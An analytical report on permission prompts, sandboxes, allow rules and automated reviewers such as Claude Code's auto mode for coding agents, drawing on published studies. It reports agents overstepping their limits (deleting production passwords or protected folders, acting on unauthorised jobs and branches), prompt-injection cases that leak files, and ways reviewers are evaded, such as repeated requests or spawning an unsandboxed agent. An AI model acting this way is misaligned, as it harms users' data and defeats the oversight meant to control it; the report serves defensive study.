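In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 178,799 sessions of agents in production use on a single day and found that sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps. The researchers, some of whom work at Alibaba and ByteDance, were measuring how much computer memory idle sessions tie up. They did not separate waits for approval from time when the agent had finished and the user was reading the result, writing the next request or doing something else. Approvals could therefore account for a large part of the idle time or almost none of it.

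*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The time this saves depends on how long Claude used to work between prompts and how long each prompt held it up, and the article gives neither figure. Suppose an agent used to work for two minutes between prompts and now works for eighteen. It would get through about 12% more work in the same time if each prompt held it up for 16 seconds, and 42% more if each held it up for a minute.

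Delay hardly matters for some work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail, and only 5 had to respond in real time. Seven of the others involved human review with relaxed timing. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. A ten-minute wait for approval would matter little to such a team, as long as the approver has other useful work and the agent doesn't ask again ten minutes later.

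### Staffing approvals for research agents

Waiting for approval wastes much more time when an agent works overnight. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Anthropic chose this story to promote auto mode, but it illustrates a real problem. If the agent had needed permission at 10:05 while the engineer was asleep, it would have stopped after five minutes of work and waited for him to wake up.

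A company could avoid this by paying people to answer requests around the clock. If an AI company ran 30,000 research agents at once and each asked for permission once an hour, reviewing the requests at 16.3 seconds each would take 489,000 seconds of human time every hour. That would require about 136 people reviewing without pause. The number of reviewers needed is proportional to both the number of agents and how often each one asks.

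| Requests per agent per hour | Time per request | People reviewing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 s (Yan's participants, approving every action) | 66 |
| 1 | 16.3 s (Hossain and colleagues, plainest screen) | 136 |
| 1 | 33.2 s (Hossain and colleagues, best screen) | 277 |
| 6 | 16.3 s | 815 |

Keeping 136 people at work around the clock takes about 570 employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting breaks and holidays. The true number is probably higher, because 16.3 seconds is a median, while the workload depends on the average, which a few requests that take several minutes raise. One request an hour is also a low estimate, since a single restructuring task can trigger dozens.

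An agent that waits 16.3 seconds each hour for approval would lose less than half of one percent of its time, provided somebody is always free to answer. The cost to the company would therefore come from the salaries of the people who approve requests rather than from delays.

The reviewers would provide little protection for the money if they performed like Anthropic's paid testers. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the 30,000 agents would make 30 dangerous requests an hour, and the reviewers would stop about 4. With the best screen and the catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured, 277 reviewers would stop about 23. If they were as strict as the volunteers in that study, who faced an unrealistic number of attacks, they would also refuse about 4,300 safe requests an hour, and each refusal could delay an experiment.

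Trained reviewers might do better than either group. But they would be judging actions from thousands of projects they had never worked on, and some requests look dangerous only to someone who knows what the agent did earlier or what the researcher wanted. The researcher has that context but can't watch hundreds of agents. If each agent makes one request an hour and each review takes 16.3 seconds, a full-time reviewer can cover about 220 agents.

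### What fails when the network is closed

A closed network needs no reviewers, but it makes some tasks impossible. A company loses less work when someone can prepare for the task in advance. The cloud version of Codex, for example, installs packages before it closes the network, and a person can download datasets and copy documentation into the project folder. This preparation falls short when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something no one anticipated, such as a dataset's description on a website.

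Live services can't be copied in advance. An agent that tests a language model usually has to send it questions through the provider's programming interface, and an agent that trains a model may have to submit jobs to a cluster of shared machines and read back the results. Without network access, a research agent can write such an experiment but can't run it. The company can open only the addresses of those services, but data can also leave through any of them. In the Claude Cowork case, files were stolen through an address that the product needed in order to work.

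In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents write documentation for open-source software inside sealed containers that could connect only to the model's provider. They reviewed 683 runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable change, and found that agents had tried to use the network in 73 of them (10.7%). In 63 of those 73 runs, a correct change did not require the network, and the agent was mostly trying to install something, build the documentation or run a checking tool. In the other 10 (1.5% of the 683), the agent was looking for outside evidence that the task required.

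A larger problem for these agents was that they missed evidence they could already reach. In a separate audit of 1,267 submissions, a third contained a gap that the agent had filled with a plausible assumption because it stopped reading before it found the decisive code, test or definition, which more access does not fix.

The 1.5% figure nevertheless underestimates how much a closed network hinders agents. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that needed information from outside the public repository, which removed much of the work that a closed network would prevent. They could count only the requests that agents made, and an agent that knows it is offline may not make any. In some of the 63 runs that didn't strictly need the network, the agent might also have found its own mistakes if it could have built the documentation and looked at it. Writing documentation also depends on the network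 much less than running experiments does.

The team did not rerun the agents with the network open because, in a pilot that allowed access, the agent found the original pull request, which contained the finished documentation, in 26 of 85 runs. A higher score with an open network might therefore show only that the agents had looked up the answer, a problem that affects any test built from public software projects. The pilot result is a good reason to block network access, though the whole team had an interest in defending that design, and two of its members work at Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.

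A clean comparison would test the same agent on the same tasks with the network open, closed and limited to an allowlist, using tasks whose solutions are not online. No published comparison of coding agents appears to meet these conditions, so any specific figure for how much a closed network changes the task success rate is probably a guess.

### Task success under restrictive security designs

Researchers have made cleaner comparisons of tools than of networks. *NOMOS* (2026) ran the same model on the AgentDojo test set with and without several defences. Its figures for ordinary tasks come from 48 runs per defence, and those for attacks from 288.

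| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | Almost unchanged | 36.5% |
| Repeat the user's request | Almost unchanged | 31.9% |
| Remove tools the task does not seem to need | 58.3% | 11.8% |
| Check each action against a written policy | 70.8% | 0% |

Marking text and repeating the request barely lowered task success, but they only prompt the model to be careful, and about a third of attacks still succeeded. Removing tools protected the agent much better but lowered task success by 21 percentage points. The filter chose tools once for the whole task, so it sometimes removed one the agent later needed. The policy check, which judged each action separately, stopped every attack and lowered task success by 8 percentage points.

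The paper proposes the policy check it tests, and the 8-point drop in task completion under that check is 4 runs out of 48, which could be chance. Removing tools lost 10 runs, so that drop is more likely to be real. If the pattern holds, how precise a restriction is matters more than how severe it is, because the agent completed more tasks under the policy check than with tools removed, and the check also stopped more attacks.

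The value of either defence depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, removing tools stops the agent from finishing about 208 tasks and prevents, on average, about a third of a successful attack. That is about 600 unfinished tasks for each attack prevented, compared with about 180 for the policy check. A company might accept that loss to protect its customers' bank details, but not to protect a test database.

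CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the agent much more. A planning model writes a program for the task before it sees any outside data. When the program runs, an email or web page can supply values, such as a date or a name, but can't add steps. This gives strong protection against prompt injection, but the planning model must write instructions for handling information it hasn't seen.

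Tests by other researchers, who were promoting competing systems, found large drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent protected by CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and none of 629 attempted attacks succeeded. Agents protected by two less restrictive systems, SecureClaw and the earlier Progent, each completed 59 tasks. *ATrust* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced task success by 34 percentage points and that DRIFT, another restrictive design, reduced it by 21.

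*AutoDojo* (2026), which mainly presents a new test rather than a rival defence, reports similar results. CaMeL protected agents best overall, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most with four of the five models. Progent reduced performance by up to 7 points.

Part of CaMeL's loss may come from how people set it up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a description of the format in which each tool returns its results, because the planner writes code for that format before seeing a result. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, but the original CaMeL evaluation included it. An ordinary agent hardly needs this information because it can look at the result and adapt. A test that omits it therefore understates how well CaMeL can perform. Writing the descriptions takes some work, but a company has to do it only once for each set of tools.

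Other losses seem to come from the design itself. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed none of the tasks involving GitHub, shopping or daily life, because the planner could not plan them completely in advance. It did better on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Agent-Sentry is another competing system, but the explanation is convincing. It suggests that coding would also suffer, because when a test fails, a coding agent has to read the error before it can know what to do next. AgentDojo contains mostly office tasks, so its scores may understate how much a plan fixed in advance would hinder a programmer.

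### What caution prevents

A restriction that slows work or leaves tasks unfinished may still be worth having if it prevents enough damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach when nobody is attacking them. Most of the team work at universities, and one works at the security company Quantstamp. They built 500 small tasks, each with a proper way to finish and at least one trap. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Deleting the passwords counts as overreach.

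The study tested four products with several models, in about 7,500 runs, and used fixed rules to detect overreach. The table shows the three models tested in every product.

| Product | Overreach with Sonnet 4.6 | With MiniMax M2.7 | With GLM 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
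| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates of 0.2% to 4.5% to its practice of asking before it continues. Rates for the other three products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also caused serious damage less often. With GLM 4.6, it triggered the most severe kind of trap in 2.0% of runs, compared with 7.4% for Claude Code.

Qu and colleagues turned permission prompts off, so this result isn't strong evidence for them. They ran Claude Code in bypass mode and Codex without prompts or a sandbox, and they disabled OpenHands's confirmation setting. No one was there to refuse an action. OpenHands's greater safety must have come from its own instructions, tools and tendency to stop, or from some difference in how the researchers ran and recorded it. They didn't compare OpenHands with its asking turned on and off while keeping everything else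 the same, so they can't show that asking made it safer.

In one recorded run, OpenHands with GLM 4.6 deleted a folder that included a file marked "do not delete" without asking the user, which counts against their explanation. In a repeat of the experiment, OpenHands also went too far in 20.0% of clean-up tasks, compared with 8.0% for Claude Code, although OpenHands still had the lowest overall rate.

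The researchers also treated OpenHands differently, giving it 600 seconds per task instead of the 300 they gave the other products, and dropping its runs that timed out. The dropped runs cannot explain OpenHands's lower rate of overreach. With GLM 4.6, 12 of 500 runs timed out, and if all 12 had contained overreach, the rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.8%, about half the rate in the other products. With MiniMax M2.7, the same assumption would raise the rate from 0.2% to 3.2%, still below the lowest rate among the other products. The effect of the longer time limit is harder to judge, because it gave OpenHands more time to look around before acting but also more time to do damage.

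A faulty detection rule slightly exaggerated the gap in overreach between OpenHands and the other products. When people checked 50 runs by hand, they disagreed with 6 of the 25 that the rules had marked as overreach, and all six came from one type of task. In the repeat experiment, OpenHands never triggered the rule for that type of task, while the other products triggered it in more than half of those tasks. If none of those cases counted as overreach, the other products' overall rates in the repeat would fall from 8.5–12.9% to about 7–11%, still above the 2.3% for OpenHands.

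The 27.7% at the top of the range is less trustworthy than the other figures because the numbers reported with it are inconsistent. Qu and colleagues report that it comes from 500 runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and that 8.8% of those runs triggered one of the most severe traps. That would be 44 runs, but they count only 14. Both percentages would fit a total of about 159 runs. Without this figure, the three less cautious products range from 5.4% to 13.5% on the shared models, and OpenHands still does better with each model.

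Caution does not seem to have reduced OpenHands's completion rate much, since it completed 74.8% of tasks, the most of the four agents. Counting the runs that timed out as failures would lower this to about 73%, close to Codex's rate. But the tasks were small and could all be finished without overreach, so caution was unlikely to stop an agent from finishing them. The time limit was also doubled, so these completion rates would not show it if caution made OpenHands take twice as long.

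These rates do not describe everyday work, because every task contained a trap. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on this experiment, adapted its tasks to provoke overreach and found it in 19.51% of them, across four agents and five models. Such tasks would be expected to produce a higher rate, but the result suggests that no product is free of the problem. In one example, all four agents exposed production passwords while moving a database to a new format.

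Telling the agent what it may touch can also reduce overreach, without making anyone wait for an answer. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had agreed to. With GLM 4.6, overreach was 17.1% without the statement and zero with it. With Sonnet 4.6, it was 15.8% and 3.9%. They regard this as a flaw in tests that state the limits, since the agent no longer has to work them out, but for a user, stating them is an easy precaution. It may not help much in general. In the larger set of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording and files, GLM 4.6 overreached in 14.4% of tasks that gave no hint about the limits and 11.8% of those that stated them, a difference that could easily be chance.

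## Reducing prompts with sandboxes and standing rules

Sandboxes and standing rules both reduce permission prompts by deciding some requests in advance. A sandbox limits what any command can reach, while an allow rule approves commands by name without limiting their effects. They provide very different amounts of protection, though they can feel much the same to a developer because the prompts stop in both cases.

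### How a sandbox replaces prompts

Claude Code's sandbox relies on security features of the operating system, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. When the agent runs a shell command, the operating system applies a fixed set of limits to the command and every program it starts. If a test command launches a script that launches another script, both scripts run under the same limits as the command.

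According to Anthropic's documentation, the command can change files in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Attempts to change files anywhere else fail. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic only to addresses on the network allowlist.

Because of these limits, Claude Code can let sandboxed commands run without asking and prompt only when a command needs to cross the boundary, for example the first time it needs a new internet address. A stricter setting keeps the usual prompts as well. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, crossings include network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and requests to run a command with wider access. In the library upgrade, a sandbox could remove up to five of the seven prompts in Manual mode if the package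 registry and the Git server were on the allowlist. The other two are for file edits, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent following a hidden instruction could send the developer's login keys to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could get around the network limit by changing a script that the developer's machine runs automatically at the next login, outside the sandbox and with full internet access. Some files inside the project folder are risky for the same reason. For example, the code editor Cursor's sandbox on macOS blocks its agent from changing a project's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit.

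### What the companies measured

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. Both companies published their figures to promote the feature, and neither explained how it measured the reduction.

Anthropic's figure measures only permission prompts, while Cursor's measures all the times an agent stops, including to ask what the user meant. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's sandbox removes twice as many prompts. If 48% of the stops by Cursor's unsandboxed agents were permission prompts, and the sandbox removed 84% of those, the agents would stop about 40% less often overall.

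The starting points probably differed too. Suppose an agent would ask for permission 100 times without a sandbox and 16 times with one. For a developer with no allow rules, the sandbox would reduce prompts by 84%. For a developer whose allow rules already covered 73 of the 84 prompts the sandbox removes, it would reduce them from 27 to 16, or by 41%.

Anthropic measured its own employees, who may work on projects that colleagues have already configured for the sandbox. Haugland doesn't say whose agents Cursor compared. About a third of requests on supported platforms run in Cursor's sandbox, and if the other two thirds come from different people doing different work, some of the 40% may be due to those differences rather than to sandboxing.

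Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode. They call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratio depends on the work and the settings. The snapshot doesn't show how much the sandbox reduced prompts, because it doesn't include how many the same work would have produced without a sandbox. The reduction would be 84% if that number was 4,500, but 40% if it was 1,200.

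Asking for approval on even 7.2% of actions can mean frequent interruptions. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour would ask about 14 times, or roughly once every four minutes. GitHub (2026) describes the benefit of its approval rules for Copilot in general terms, as "reducing unnecessary prompts".

The 84% and 40% figures don't measure how much work the agents finished. An agent that gives up on a blocked command may produce no prompt. Cursor checked for this problem by running its internal benchmark with and without the sandbox, and found that agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for wider access. After Cursor changed the error messages to identify the restriction that blocked the command, performance improved "significantly", according to Haugland, who gives no scores.

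The figures don't measure missed harm either. Anthropic says the sandbox "safely" reduces prompts, but its announcement contains no count of dangerous actions with and without it. The removed prompts might all have been for harmless commands, or a few might have been for deletions inside the project that a careful person would have refused.

### The cost of maintaining the boundary

Somebody has to configure the sandbox to allow what the work requires, which is hard to predict. Haugland writes that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic tests and builds. A test suite might save temporary results in the developer's home folder or fetch sample data from a server, and the developer may learn this only when the sandbox blocks it.

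Some programs can't run inside a sandbox at all. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of Linux running within Windows, where a sandboxed command can't start a Windows program. The suggested remedy is to add the command to an exclusion list so that it runs outside the sandbox. Other commands that don't fit the sandbox's limits, such as those that need an address missing from the allowlist, trigger ordinary prompts again. A developer whose work changes often may therefore see far less than an 84% reduction in prompts.

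People have a reason to prefer a wide boundary, because a narrow one interrupts them today, while the drawbacks of a wide one stay hidden until something goes wrong. As Anthropic described Claude Code in October 2025, a user could respond to a network request outside the boundary by refusing it, allowing it once or changing the configuration permanently. Of the two ways to approve a request, only the permanent change stops the same prompt from returning. Each permanent approval may be reasonable by itself, but the list of them only grows.

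OpenAI's published configuration for its own offices widens the file boundary to let Codex write anywhere in a developer's `~/development` folder, which presumably holds many projects. This saves a prompt whenever a task involves two of them, but the sandbox wouldn't prevent an accident like one in the sessions that *Options, Not Clicks* examined, where an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. The configuration still forbids running Codex without a sandbox and requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses.

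The sandbox in GitHub Copilot allows outbound network access by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. This spares developers the network prompts, which Haugland says are the most common kind in Cursor, but it does little to stop a stolen file from leaving the machine. Judged only by the number of prompts, this sandbox would look better than one with an allowlist.

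Developers may bypass a strict sandbox if it is too troublesome, which leaves them with less protection than if they had kept a looser one. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to Codex's mode with no enforced limits, approve commands they don't fully understand, or write allow rules that are far too broad. This is the company's own account in support of an automated reviewer, and it includes no figures on how many people switched or why.

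Microsoft's editor has separate settings for prompts and the sandbox, so a user can turn off prompts and keep the sandbox on. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that an active sandbox still confines terminal commands when a user has chosen to skip every prompt. It doesn't confine all of the agent's other tools.

### How long a rule lasts and how much it allows

A person can usually approve an action just once, for the rest of the session, or permanently, but it isn't always obvious from the button which one they are choosing. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" in Claude Code lasts until the session ends for a file edit, but permanently in that project for a shell command. Microsoft advises people who are unsure to approve an action just once.

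How much a rule allows usually matters more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer gets tired of approving `python run_tests.py` and allows every command that begins with `python`. The agent can now write a program that deletes a folder of customer records and run it with `python cleanup.py`. No prompt appears, because the command matches the rule. Since the agent can write the programs it runs, the rule hardly limits it.

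A rule for one code formatter is much narrower. A formatter changes the spacing and line breaks in source files, and if the result is bad, the developer can usually restore the old version from Git. Some formatters load extra code from the project, so even this rule isn't perfectly safe, but the developer can at least say what the command is for. Anthropic makes the same distinction when a user enters auto mode, keeping narrow rules such as those for formatters and dropping rules for whole programming languages, any shell command and package managers' "run" commands. It admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

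Even a rule for one exact command can allow more than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If a developer permits the command permanently on Monday and the agent edits the script on Friday, the new code runs under the old permission.

Broad rules are common in Codex as well as in Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. They also found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. With that rule, an agent inside the sandbox could start a second agent with no sandbox and no prompts.

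Long lists of rules don't necessarily stop the prompts. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's templates for Claude Code, which contained more than 80 allow rules covering programs such as `git`, `find` and `curl`. Prompts kept appearing because the agent often joined several commands into one line, and the permission system compared the whole line with the rules. Comparing the whole line is safer, because a rule that approved any line beginning with `git` would also approve one that checked the project's status and then erased the developer's files. But the developer was still interrupted despite having already given up a good deal of protection, since `find` can delete files and `curl` can upload them.

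Rules could instead follow the limits a person had in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* tests a system called ConLeash, which offers choices such as allowing a search tool to look only in the sales folder. Choosing "always allow" for the same tool would later let the agent search the whole home folder. The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 uses of outside tools, and counted 291 that went beyond what the user had earlier approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, while "always allow" flagged none because it permits every later use of a tool the user has approved.

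Those 278 flags come to between five and six prompts per session, compared with about 29 if the system asked about every use, a reduction of up to 81% before counting any false alarms. The researchers who built ConLeash also decided what counted as going beyond an approval. By their criteria, one use in five did so, which suggests that most uses were harmless. In their experiment with 16 people, participants chose a permanent but limited permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and a permanent, unlimited one in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts. Before the experiment, 13 of the 16 said they use "always allow" simply to make prompts go away, so an option to grant a narrower permanent permission may satisfy much of the same wish.

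A rule set to "ask" doesn't reduce prompts because, as Yan notes, the user still has to decide on each covered action as it comes up.

### When removing a prompt costs protection

Wang and colleagues argue that every security mechanism in current agents forces a choice between protecting people and sparing them fatigue. They write that prompts protect well but wear people out, "always allow" relieves the fatigue but quietly widens what the agent can do, and a sandbox helps only if someone has configured it correctly. When they sorted 21 products by security and convenience, they rated Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as secure but demanding, and placed Claude Code and Cursor in the middle. Only research prototypes offered high security with little effort.

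The researchers based these placements on their own judgement of documentation and published reports, without a user study. They also rated prompts by what an attentive person would stop. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so removing a prompt that people like them answer would sacrifice much less protection.

Let c be the catch rate, as before, and let b be the share of dangerous actions that the sandbox makes harmless. The share of dangerous actions that do damage is 1 − c with prompts alone and 1 − b with the sandbox alone, so replacing the prompts with the sandbox improves protection whenever b is greater than c.

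Suppose the sandbox stops half of all dangerous actions. That is a large improvement on someone with the testers' catch rate, who would have stopped about 14%. But it is worse than someone as careful as the volunteers who used the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who would have stopped about 76%. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor has reported b, the share of dangerous actions stopped, for its sandbox, and it must vary with the danger. It should be close to 100% for uploads to an address that isn't on the allowlist. It may be zero for uploads through an approved address, because Claude Code's proxy checks where traffic is going but not what it contains.

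A sandbox provides almost no protection against damage inside the project folder, because it doesn't distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. Several developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within the allowed workspace. A prompt that someone reads still adds protection in these cases.

An allow rule removes a prompt without putting another safeguard in its place, so it loses whatever the person would have caught. For a formatter, that is next to nothing. For `python`, it could be a great deal, unless the developer would have approved every Python command without looking. In that case the prompts were already giving no protection, and the rule only makes that visible.

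Keeping the prompts alongside the sandbox would protect people a little more. If the sandbox stops half of the dangerous actions and a person catches 13.6% of the rest, 43 in 100 dangerous actions get through instead of 50. But the person also has to answer all the harmless prompts. If each prompt takes 16.3 seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the person would spend about 67 hours reviewing for each additional dangerous action stopped.

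The trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe fits allow rules better than sandboxes, because a good sandbox can both reduce fatigue and improve security. The drawbacks are that people have to configure the sandbox and that some work can't run inside it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they say that sandboxes sacrifice flexibility.

Wang and colleagues' point about permissions that only grow applies to both. Claude Code lists a user's rules and the files they come from, so people can delete old ones. The researchers believe people rarely do, though they offer no usage data. A rule that stopped only unnecessary prompts can become dangerous when the work changes, for instance if a command that once ran against a test database now runs against a live one.

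The prompts that remain at the boundary also need protection from repeated requests. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an attacker who could keep asking for the same approval always got it eventually. With limits on repeated requests, including a lockout after refusals, the attack still worked 45% to 60% of the time. The approver was simulated, so the exact rates mean little, but a person who refuses a request the first time may well approve it by the tenth. When there was no attack, their system averaged less than one prompt per task, and the agent completed all 97 ordinary tasks.

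Someone still has to decide whether an agent may go beyond what its sandbox or standing rules allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

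## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can decide on an agent's requests without interrupting anyone, and it doesn't get tired. But it misses some dangerous actions and blocks some safe ones. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and several university teams have tested it.

### How auto mode decides

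In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent take many actions without review. The agent can read and search files, edit files inside the project folder, and run commands covered by narrow allow rules. The reviewer judges everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

It does this in two stages. A fast filter reads the session record and outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it outputs "block", the same model rereads the record, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

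The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off security logs and deploying to a live system without the usual checks. The reviewer has to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

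When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system normally goes back to asking a person for approval. If the agent is running in an automated script with nobody to ask, the session ends instead.

### What the reviewer does not see

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

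Anthropic also withholds the results of those actions, such as the text of files and web pages, from the reviewer, because hidden instructions are usually in those results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The reviewer never reads the file, so it sees only an upload of passwords that nothing in the user's messages justifies. A separate scanner checks incoming text for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

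Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer different information. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also saw the agent's explanations and the results. When it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer often lacks facts it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. By August, Anthropic was supplying some of the missing facts by giving the reviewer the state of the Git repository before commands that could discard unsaved work, and by checking whether the destination of a push was public or private. These facts would be harder for the agent to distort than its own account of what it is doing.

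### Error rates at each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

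The second stage can only release actions that the filter has blocked, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. It released about 95% of the safe actions that the filter had blocked, but also about 11% of the blocked overreach.

That trade was probably necessary to make the product usable. In a session of 500 reviewed actions, nearly all of them safe, the filter alone would block about 42 safe ones and reach the limit of twenty refusals before the session was half over. Both stages together would block 2 on average, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.7 from sampling error in the 0.4% rate. False blocks probably come in clusters, so many sessions would have none and a few would have several. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions included some that pass by rule without review. If they did, the rate among reviewed actions would be higher than 0.4%.

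Even a low false-block rate can mean that most refusals are wrong. If one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would refuse about five safe actions for every dangerous one. A developer who checked a few of these refusals might reasonably conclude that the reviewer was too strict.

The 17% miss rate comes from 9 cases out of 52, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 cases, which is impossible in a single run, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

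The true miss rate for overreach may be higher than 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any overreach nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the filter and choose what the reviewer reads, and a system usually does better on the examples used to adjust it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

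Repeated attempts could let through many more dangerous actions than a 17% miss rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that tried the same dangerous action three times would have a 43% chance of getting it approved at least once. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because the reviewer would probably refuse a near copy for the same reason, but the calculation shows why the limit on consecutive refusals matters.

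Anthropic also had outside companies attack auto mode, and says it used the findings to strengthen the reviewer.

### Tests by university researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested whether auto mode stops an agent from making changes the user has not authorised. They wrote 128 requests, many of them vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". They placed similar jobs, files and branches that the agent was not authorised to touch near the right ones. They used a fixed rule to determine which ones the agent was allowed to change, then checked each of the 253 changes it attempted.

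| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Ji and colleagues point out that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But two of their four kinds of task resemble examples Anthropic gives of what auto mode should block. One is deleting old branches after a vague request, and the other is cancelling the wrong person's job. Auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks.

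The file edits exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the test replaced real systems with imitations whose records were files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the command it needed, it edited those records, and auto mode allowed the edits. On a real cluster, editing a list of jobs would not cancel a job. The gap is more serious in projects where files control a live system.

A language model labelled each of the 253 actions as authorised or unauthorised. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. At that rate, the person would disagree with about 30 of the 253. Even if all 30 were authorised actions that auto mode allowed and the model mislabelled as unauthorised, auto mode would still have missed 76% of the unauthorised actions.

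Auto mode also made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 in bypass mode. The test dates from April 2026 and used only one model. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

A second weakness is that a reviewer may be unable to identify what a command such as `make clean` does from its text, because the details are in a project file. Auto mode's reviewer can consider a script the agent has just written, but it doesn't read files that were already in the project.

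For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. They paired each with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when the team replaced auto mode's reviewer with its own system, Caper. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, shows the reviewer what changed, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves them.

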